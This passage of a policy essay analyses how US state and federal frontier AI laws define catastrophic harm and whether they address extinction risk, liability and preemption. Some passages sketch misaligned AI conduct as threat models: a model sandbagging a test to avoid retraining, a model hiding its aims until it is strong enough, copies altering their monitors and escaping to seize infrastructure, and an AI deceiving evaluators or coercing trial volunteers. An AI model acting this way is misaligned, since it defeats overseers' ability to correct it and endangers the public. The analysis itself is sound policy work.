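Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 may not have been decisive, because he later signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models and ignores whether a company uses them for trivial or critical work. The biggest change was the lighter burden on developers, since SB 53 has no ban on unreasonably risky releases, no shutdown requirement and no outside audit. By then Newsom also had a report from his own expert group, whose evidence may have persuaded him. Either explanation is more plausible than a sudden change in his views on extinction.

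### Harms below the line

Other critics accept that catastrophes matter but say legislators are neglecting people whom AI already harms. The congressional letter listed misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Chatbots have since been linked to deaths as well. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* recounts the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family is suing OpenAI, which says he misused the product.

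The American definition normally excludes deaths like his, however many there are, because they, like the 60 separate poisonings, do not arise from a single incident. A law written for sudden disasters can therefore fail to cover a product that kills more people than the disasters it does cover.

Wiener called the congressional argument "bad-faith whataboutism". His defenders' better reply is that other statutes deal with these harms. The New Republic notes that California already had laws on deceptive election content, sexual deepfakes and employment discrimination, and that it has since required companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Newsom similarly mentioned in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month. In New York, Bores told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, 2025) that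 he had separate bills on deepfakes and data transparency, while colleagues were working on jobs. He chose extreme harms for the RAISE Act because few others were addressing them.

This reply depends on the other statutes working. A notice that a chatbot is not human might do little for a teenager in crisis who already knows that. According to Astral Codex Ten, a deepfake ban that Newsom signed in 2024 was quickly found unconstitutional. Congress could also override many state AI laws at once. These are good reasons to strengthen the laws on chatbots and deepfakes, but not to repeal a law on pathogens. Legislators could address both kinds of harm, although a state has limited time and staff to enforce the laws.

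### How the public responds to extinction

In a Gallup poll from October 2025, 80% of Americans favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. That result doesn't show which dangers people had in mind or how much they would do about them.

In a British study in March 2026, the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction came last with 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study measured some behaviour as well as opinion. The results may not apply to the United States, where the laws in question were passed.

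The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years.

These results suggest that a politician who privately feared extinction would have good reason to talk about power cuts and bioweapons in public. A politician who cared only about power cuts and bioweapons would talk about them too, so the sponsors' silence about extinction is weak evidence that they did not care about it and equally weak evidence that they hid their concern. Talking about extinction may work better with legislators than with voters. The campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

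Critics often fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public attitudes, and legislators with crowded schedules may behave differently.

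Support for SB 1047 depended on how pollsters described it. After opponents released a poll with hostile wording, people from both sides agreed on a neutral version, according to Astral Codex Ten. Californians then favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, though the result doesn't show whether they supported it because they were worried about extinction.

### What a law's origin can show

SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and California courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear. The committee's references to deceptive models and to the extinction statement would support reading the term to cover a capable system that resists correction, as well as ordinary software that malfunctions.

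Both sides of the debate over SB 1047 also had possible conflicts of interest. Ball reported that Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services under the bill. Hendrycks then announced that he would give up his stake. Lovely points out that Andreessen Horowitz, on the other side, had invested in OpenAI and in Li's start-up. These ties are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false.

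A sponsor's motive does not show whether a law will work. Writing in Forbes in June 2024, the economist James Broughel read SB 1047 as a bill about existential risk and praised Wiener's concern for humanity, but he expected it to fail because developers cannot predict every way a model might misbehave and terrorists would ignore the law. The first argument is a serious problem for any law that relies on safety tests. The second is weaker, because SB 1047 imposed its duties on the companies whose models terrorists might use.

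## Whether preventing mass-casualty events also prevents extinction

A defender of the American laws can accept that they never mention extinction and still claim that they guard against it. The argument has four premises:

1. Extinction would kill more than 50 people, so it falls within the definition of catastrophic risk.
2. The conduct listed in that definition covers the main ways in which AI might cause extinction.
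3. Precautions that make mass-casualty events less likely also make extinction less likely.
4. Developers' duties grow with the size of the danger.

If all four are true, a law that prevents mass-casualty events also prevents extinction. But each has exceptions, which matter far more for misaligned AI than for engineered viruses.

### Losing influence without a single incident

Any sudden event that killed everyone would exceed the harm threshold. But the deaths must arise from a single incident, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to extinction that may not involve one. In this scenario, companies, governments and individuals replace people with AI one decision at a time, because AI does the work better or more cheaply. No AI system rebels, and no model suddenly becomes much more capable.

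The argument starts from why economies and governments serve people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, which Kulveit and colleagues consider more important and easier to overlook. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose that income, and companies would lose that reason to serve them. Deliberate control would weaken too, because a strike by workers nobody needs would achieve little, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens.

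Competition makes automation hard to refuse, since a firm that kept people in charge of every investment would lose business to one that did not. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because few people will train for years for a job that a machine may soon take, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers gives employers another reason to automate. Companies that grow rich this way can then spend money to shape laws and public opinion.

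The process could end in two ways. People might live comfortably on dividends or government payments while losing any say over what the economy is for. This need not involve any deaths or property loss, so it would never reach the harm threshold, although Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities. Billions might die, but over decades and from many causes.

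A lawyer could defend the first premise by pointing to how such a process might end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". If that event were the collapse of an AI-run food network, a court might call it the single incident. But a frontier model would still have to do one of the listed things during the collapse, and precautions at that stage would come decades too late. The paper also places much of the risk management outside AI companies, in how society adopts AI and whether people can meet their basic needs.

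In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that events would unfold so smoothly. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the protest movements and political conflicts that people would start once they saw what was happening. People also act on their beliefs about a technology, even false ones, much as a false rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run that ruins a sound bank. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause upheaval before AI had the abilities people feared.

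This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that simply extends current trends. It is a weaker objection to the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect some resistance and explain why it might fail. Much may depend on timing, because workers have more power while employers still need them. In either case, a law on pathogens and escaped models is poorly suited to this problem, and tax, labour and competition law would probably do more.

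### Disasters without a weapon, a crime or an escape

The definition includes help with weapons and evading control, the two most discussed routes to extinction. But it can miss disasters that start from legitimate work. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to design a bacterium that digests plastic waste. Scientists review every step, but the organism turns out to destroy cereal crops, and a billion people starve. All the deaths result from one release, yet the bacterium is not a weapon, and the model committed no crime and did exactly what its users wanted. Similarly, bad advice from a supervised model to a foreign government in a border crisis could start a nuclear war.

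Unsupervised conduct qualifies only if it is a cyberattack or one of four crimes, so an honest design error would not qualify even if the supervision was not "meaningful". The state could argue that it was not meaningful if the scientists approved designs they did not understand. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, so such approval may be common.

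The definition covers misalignment better if courts read "evading the control" broadly. A model that deliberately failed a test to avoid being retrained would arguably be evading control, even if it never left its developer's servers. A model with harmful aims would usually have to deceive somebody to pursue them, so this reading would cover most of the cases that alignment researchers worry about.

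### Whether the same precautions reduce both risks

The chance of extinction from a mass-casualty event equals the chance that such an event happens multiplied by the chance that it ends in extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an event over a decade is 10% and the chance that it ends in extinction is 1%. The chance of extinction over the decade is then 0.1%. If precautions halve the risk of mass-casualty events of every size, the chance of extinction also halves, to 0.05%. If they halve the total risk by preventing only events too small to cause extinction, each remaining event is twice as likely to end in extinction, and the chance of extinction stays at 0.1%.

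Nuclear war shows how far preventing mass casualties can differ from preventing extinction. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites Toby Ord's estimates of about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century and about a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save lives but a less efficient way to prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley think the two aims largely coincide for pandemics and AI.

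Within AI safety, though, a safeguard against one danger may do nothing about another. A developer could spend most of its budget on filters that block questions about pathogens and on catching hackers who misuse its model. These measures might prevent several attacks that would each kill hundreds of people, but filtering users' questions does not change the model's own goals.

The statutes require a large developer to address this problem. According to the text in AGORA, its framework must cover risks from internal use, including those from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". California and the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly require the developer to describe how it "approaches" these risks. The New York State Senate's text is a little stricter, requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. None of the three states sets a minimum amount of work,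 so a company could write long chapters on pathogens and cyberattacks and only two pages on misalignment.

Broughel expected SB 1047 to do little about existential risk, partly because developers cannot foresee every way a model might misbehave. That objection applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which relies on companies' own tests, but tests that miss some dangers can still be useful. If a company's tests catch one in five equally dangerous models, they remove a fifth of the danger. Broughel also warned that a shutdown switch for an AI system running the electricity grid would give hackers a new target, but SB 53 does not require such a switch.

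### Whether smaller disasters would come first

Laws against mass-casualty events might also help prevent extinction indirectly. After an AI accident that killed 60 people, officials would investigate, companies would change their methods, and the public would demand stricter rules. People might learn enough from small disasters to avoid one that kills everyone.

A misaligned AI that could plan might never give people a warning to learn from. Shulman and Thornley think it would have reason to perform well in training and hide its aims until AI systems were together strong enough to overcome any human response.

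A clean record would be weak evidence of safety if a model with hidden aims could conceal them well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden aims. If such a model would conceal them perfectly, a year without incidents leaves that chance at 10%. If it had a 50% chance of revealing them during the year, a clean record would lower the chance to about 5%.

Perfect concealment is difficult, however, and weaker systems have already failed at it. Shulman and Thornley mention a robot hand that used a camera trick to convince human evaluators that it was completing its task, and a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, they found that the model's real goal was to go as far right as possible. Nobody was hurt in either case. If misaligned systems do give warnings, many will probably be like these, far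 below 50 casualties, and a regulator that waited for deaths would miss them.

### Care in proportion to the danger

The American laws give a large developer the same list of duties whether it foresees 51 serious injuries or a billion deaths. The developer's framework "may include" several tiers of capability thresholds, so one tier is enough. New York's fines depend on the "severity of the violation", and a judge might consider neglect of an extinction risk especially severe, but the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

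California's finding on proportionate care, which New York's amended act repeats, supports the fourth premise. The finding creates no duty, but developers do have a duty to describe in their frameworks how they apply safeguards "based on the results of assessments", and this also supports the premise. A developer that discovered a danger to billions of people would struggle to explain why it had chosen the same safeguards as for a danger to 60. It could avoid this difficulty by testing only whether a model might pass the 50-casualty line, because a yes-or-no result would not show how large the danger was.

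Developers also have their own reason to take more care over extinction, because their owners and staff would die too. But a company that delays a model bears the whole cost of the delay and shares the safety benefit with everyone else, and its rivals may go ahead with their own models anyway.

### A virus, a takeover and a slow decline

The four premises work best for an engineered pandemic. Suppose a terrorist group asks a frontier model for help designing a virus. The developer doesn't know whether the virus would kill 200 people or everyone, but often it doesn't need to know, because refusing the request, closing the account and protecting the model from theft would help either way.

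Shulman and Thornley split the existential risk from engineered pathogens into the chance that a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and the chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. They set both at 10% for illustration, which gives an overall risk of 1%. Safer research that halved the chance of an outbreak would cut the overall risk to 0.5%. A network that monitored wastewater for new pathogens might then halve the chance that an outbreak became a catastrophe, cutting the overall risk to 0.25%. Frontier AI laws mainly affect the chance of an outbreak, while public health agencies remain responsible for stopping its spread.

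Broughel also pointed out that many of the people who might misuse AI may live outside California, and geography does limit state laws. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a group abroad could use a foreign model that the act doesn't cover. Broughel preferred to rely on the military, law enforcement and international cooperation, which could reach such a group, but a government can pursue terrorists and regulate developers at the same time.

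A sudden takeover would also fit the definition. For example, thousands of copies of one model working inside an AI company could alter the software that monitors them, copy themselves to outside computers, and seize control of power and communications networks. The copies would be evading control, and a court would probably treat their coordinated attack as one incident. Preventing the takeover would be difficult, however, because the company may have assessed the model and wrongly found it safe.

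Competition makes that mistake more likely. Suppose five companies have similar models, each with a true 5% chance of causing a disaster, and they estimate the risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. If each company releases its model only when its estimate is below 2%, only the company that most underestimated the risk will go ahead. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse. It is a serious problem for laws that let each company set its own capability thresholds. Publishing the assessments would help a little, because outsiders could see that one company's estimate was far below the others'.

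The argument that preventing mass-casualty events also prevents extinction fails if humans lose influence slowly. Every developer could comply with all three state laws while supervised, well-behaved models replaced clerks, then managers, then senior officials. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They suggest first developing ways to measure how much influence people have lost.

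### The cost-benefit case without extinction

Shulman and Thornley conclude that a government can justify spending heavily on preventing catastrophes without taking any view about extinction. They assess a ten-year programme of work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI, using the dollar values that American agencies assign to saving a life in road safety decisions. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

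| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Each American's chance of dying if one happens | At least 5 in 9 |
| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the programme | Less than $400 billion |

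These assumptions are deliberately cautious. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the programme would be worth its cost even without counting the benefit to future generations. Shulman and Thornley think that a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

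They allow up to $10 billion of the total for AI safety and governance. On the cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000. If a state law cost developers a hypothetical $1 billion over ten years, it would need to lower that chance by only about one in 650,000.

The reduction in risk is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match everything known about this one, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible if the total risk is near 1.85% a decade, their estimate based on Ord's figures, but it would be impossible if the total were below 0.1%. They acknowledge that the estimates for AI are the most speculative.

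The case for pandemic spending has firmer support, because AI has no comparable record of disasters. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than the pandemic measures would cost, even if nothing worse than COVID-19 ever happened.

The calculation also gives only partial support to the frontier AI laws. The programme's AI measures are government-funded research into safety and governance, so the calculation does not show that company safety plans are worth their cost. The overlap that Shulman and Thornley find between saving lives and preventing extinction concerns events that kill at least 5 billion people. The overlap may be much smaller for measures that prevent accidents with 60 deaths.

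### Why some people would want more

Cost-benefit analysis of this kind counts the deaths of people alive now and perhaps of the next generation, but leaves out the loss of all later generations. Parfit thought this loss made killing everyone far worse than killing 99% of humanity. Someone could reach a similar view without counting future people if they cared about the survival of what earlier generations built.

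The disagreement affects decisions about projects like refuges. A well-stocked refuge might let a few thousand people survive a pandemic and rebuild. It would save too few lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it could keep a terrible disaster from ending humanity. Shulman and Thornley would count citizens' moral concern as a benefit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on such projects.

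They don't want governments to go much further, because a policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would reject it. They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test, leaving less risk for further measures to remove.

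People's answers to Parfit's question depend heavily on how researchers ask it. In a 2019 study that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

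A legislator who agreed with Parfit would want AI developers to treat extinction as a separate category and to put more effort into addressing misalignment than its expected death toll alone would justify. A legislator who disagreed could accept a law that weighted disasters in proportion to their size, as the EU's definition does.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on any of these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic in only a few ways, all of which fail for extinction by AI. There are no past cases of AI wiping out a species, so forecasters have nothing like an insurer's records of car accidents. Nor do they have a model like the one astronomers use to calculate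 the odds of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and the laws of physics. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ enormously.

In a forecasting tournament from late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the forecasting experts gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph.

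A good track record on other questions does not show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

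Their objection extends to disasters short of extinction. When billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic steps such as halting AI development, so an unfounded estimate of 1% can do great damage. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would support policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

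In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply published by Lawfare, Tokson (2024) points out that this principle would invalidate many existing laws, since governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. When a technology poses a serious but uncertain risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. He considered SB 1047 a small step in that direction.

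Tokson also thinks the probabilities are better founded than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. A forecaster can separately estimate the chance that people build AI more capable than themselves, the chance that it is misaligned, and the chance that it then destroys humanity. Each estimate can draw on some relevant history, including narrow systems that already outperform people, documented cases of misaligned AI, and the many species that humans have driven to extinction. Multiplying the three chances gives an overall estimate.

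Multiplying the three answers also compounds their errors. If each could be ten times too high, the product could be a thousand times too high. Tokson relies partly on a survey in which he reports that most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent, but the median in a 2022 survey cited by Shulman and Thornley was 5%. Maximin has a different weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If they might be right, both regulating and not regulating could end in extinction, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

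Tokson's argument still shows that governments need not wait for reliable numbers, and modest policies need much less certainty than drastic ones. The forecasting experts' median of 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work would pay for itself by removing about 3% of that risk. Halting AI development would cost vastly more and would need far stronger evidence. SB 53 is much closer to the modest policies because it bans no releases.

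## Bans, lawsuits and immunity tied to the threshold

A definition of mass harm takes effect only when a legislature attaches a duty, a penalty or a defence to it. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" to define which models a company could not release. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026 used a similar definition to prevent victims of certain disasters from suing.

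### The release ban in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol, and make sure the developer could shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put suitable safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have offered the model to the public or used it for much beyond training and testing.

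"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, in which a court asks what a sensible person would have done in the defendant's place. The bill would have required judges to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. That comparison would have raised the standard as the industry learned. If every company neglected misalignment, each could have cited the others' neglect in its defense, but the bill did not make industry practice conclusive. Courts have sometimes found a common practice careless, as in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although few tug companies supplied them.

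The shutdown requirement covered training runs and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, including modified versions. Developers also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, as it could if a power company depended on the model. The shutdown requirement would have helped against a misaligned model if people noticed the problem in time, but not against a copy that had already escaped to someone else's servers.

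California's attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. The maximum penalty was 10% of the market price of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. A developer with a $1 billion training run could have owed $100 million for a first violation. But the state could collect this penalty only if the violation had killed or injured someone, damaged property, involved theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The state did not have to wait for a disaster as large as those in the definition of critical harm, which determined what developers had to guard against.

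The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop. A fine would be useless after extinction, so the injunction would have been the more important power against that risk.

### New York's ban and California's disclosure rules

The original RAISE Act had a similar release ban. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) gives the act's penalties as $10 million to $30 million. Those figures are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the smallest training budget the act covered, so New York may have converted SB 1047's percentages into fixed sums.

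The March 2026 amendment removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The ban was probably the broadest of the duties Governor Hochul had objected to.

| Law or bill | What large developers must do about mass harm | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed | Take reasonable care; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
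| Original RAISE Act, repealed | Use appropriate safeguards; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million |
| California SB 53 | Assess, manage and disclose the risk | $1 million per violation |
| Amended RAISE Act | Assess, manage and disclose the risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Assess, manage and disclose the risk; pay for a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

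Under SB 53, a company that finds a catastrophic risk can still release the model, but it can create a ban for itself. If its framework promises not to release a model above a capability threshold and the company releases one anyway, the attorney general can sue. The company can weaken the promise first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.1% of what a company would have spent on a $1 billion training run. A fine this small is unlikely to stop a company that would lose more by delaying a release. The threat of private lawsuits may be a stronger deterrent, because people injured by a model could use the company's breach of its own published safety plan as evidence.

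### The dispute over the original RAISE Act

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier opposed the RAISE Act in 2025, while it still contained the release ban. Salib's reply, published by the Institute for Law & AI, summarises Frazier's objections. Frazier thought the fines might be too small to matter to large companies and too large for small ones. He expected New York's attorney general to have too few staff and to use them badly. He also found terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" ambiguous, and doubted there were enough independent auditors to check compliance. He preferred a single federal regime and supported a ban on state AI laws.

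Salib, who is sceptical of AI regulation in general, replied that these complaints would count against almost any law, because all statutes contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited resources. He thought RAISE handled the trade-offs well, since it applied only to companies that spent at least $100 million on training, let them choose their own safeguards, and did not allow private parties to sue under it. He argued that one state law could not create a patchwork of conflicting rules, and that other states would find it easier to copy a good law than to write an incompatible one. If conflicts appeared, Congress could override the state laws then.

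States copied one another, as Salib expected, although they copied California's model. His prediction that Congress would offer nothing soon was less accurate, because two House members introduced a detailed safety bill about a year later.

Bullock (2026), who favours these laws, supports Frazier's doubts about enforcement, arguing in *Congress Should Do Something* that Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex audit programme for technology companies based elsewhere. Frazier's concern about small fines applies more strongly to the amended RAISE Act. But rejecting the law and waiting for Congress, which had still not passed a replacement in December 2026, would have solved neither problem.

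### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for harms above a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The protection would have included disasters in which a model helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

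Recklessness means knowingly disregarding a serious risk. A developer that forgot an obvious safety test would usually have been negligent but not reckless, so it would have kept its protection. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when its activity is highly dangerous. She also expected intent to be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. The bill required a public safety plan but provided no way to enforce that requirement.

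Near the threshold, the shield could have reduced a developer's liability when more people died. Suppose a careless developer's model killed 99 people. Their families could sue, and the loss would be about $1.4 billion at the transport department's value of $14.2 million per life. If one more person died, the shield would apply and all 100 families could lose their claims.

OpenAI supported the bill and told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed Illinois SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers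 liable when their models seriously harmed a child.

In 1957, Congress set a precedent for limiting the liability of an industry that might cause a disaster. The Price-Anderson Act capped what nuclear operators owe after an accident, partly because private insurers would not cover the full risk. In return, operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund for victims. SB 3444 had no such fund, so victims would have borne the loss themselves or relied on public help.

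Experts told Munis in April 2026 that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The law firm Steptoe's list of enacted laws, updated on 3 August (Steptoe 2026), includes SB 315 but not SB 3444 or SB 3261. By then, Illinois had chosen to regulate frontier developers without giving them the immunity proposed in SB 3444. That bill will expire with the current General Assembly in January 2027 unless legislators pass it first.

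### Suing over a disaster nobody survives

Lawsuits make companies more careful when they expect to pay for the harm they cause. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. The incentive stops growing with the death toll well before that point. At $14.2 million per life, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for about 70,000 deaths. Further deaths would cost its owners nothing, because they can lose only what they have invested. They therefore have no more financial reason to avoid an accident that kills a billion people than one that kills 100,000.

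Ordinary liability could still work quite well for disasters that kill between 100 and 70,000 people. SB 3444 would have removed it across that whole range for any developer that had published its reports and had not been reckless.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible". In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed a way for lawsuits to deter even uninsurable disasters. Courts would award punitive damages, money beyond what compensates the victim, when an AI system caused a small harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Participants who became ill could sue, and the developer would also pay for the risk that a system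 willing to deceive people in pursuit of a goal might have done something much worse.

Punitive damages would depend on the expected harm from the larger disaster. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, which is an expected loss of about $116 billion. If the flaw behind that risk is likely to lead to 100 lawsuits over smaller accidents, each should carry about $1.16 billion in punitive damages. The developer would then pay, on average, the full expected loss, and would have a reason to fix the flaw before release.

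Weil would also apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI systems, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. He would require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that might have to pay a huge claim would want to inspect a model before covering it.

US constitutional law is a serious obstacle to the awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards could be much more than nine times the compensation. A drug-trial patient who received $5 million in compensation could therefore expect at most about $45 million in punitive damages, or 4% of the $1.16 billion in the example. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. The court has let juries consider harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused, which Weil's defenders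 could cite, but it has never approved an award based on the possible death of everyone.

Courts would also need to estimate the chance of extinction, and a tenfold error would make the award ten times too large or too small. Excessive awards could keep useful models off the market. Mandatory insurance would only partly solve the payment problem. If the flaw were likely to cause only one smaller accident, the award in that case would have to be the full $116 billion, which few companies or insurers could pay.

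The proposal also depends on small accidents happening first. It suits a model that openly cuts corners, because its minor failures resemble the major one it could cause. If a misaligned model behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, courts would have no smaller case to decide. The developer's expected punitive damages would then be close to zero, however dangerous the model was. For that risk, a power to stop development or release would be more useful than a lawsuit.

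Some legislators want to make it easier to sue AI developers. Munis reports that Weil has worked on liability bills with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island. In October 2026 a House Democrat released draft legislation to help people sue developers when AI harms them, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### The Great American AI Act

Congress could preempt the state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. The White House has sometimes blocked a state bill without preemption. In February 2026, officials told a Utah senator that they were "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill with the same compute threshold as California's. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

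On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft reused the states' thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It would have required large developers to publish frontier AI frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

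The last phrase caused most of the problems. A document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed California laws on training data and watermarking among those the draft would affect, and Roll Call reports that it described the three frontier laws as "federalized". Bullock expected courts to go further and look at what a state law did in practice. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a child-safety rule for chatbots might be struck down if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

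Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze in a letter of 16 June. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet but would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block stronger state laws from 2027 through 2029. He would have accepted directly exchanging the state frontier laws for federal ones. The Commerce Department could write detailed rules for safety plans, whereas a company can satisfy SB 53 with a short, vague document.

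Eight days after the draft appeared, the federal government restricted a model without using any definition of mass harm. Concerned about hacking, the Trump administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. He objected that officials had improvised with powers not designed for AI and had given the company no due process.

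### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the June framework, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026). It became the main AI safety bill in Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' casualty and property figures and the single-incident condition, but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the conduct that can qualify. The definition could therefore cover a case in which a criminal used a model to write malware and then personally attacked a hospital, which the state laws' definitions probably would not cover.

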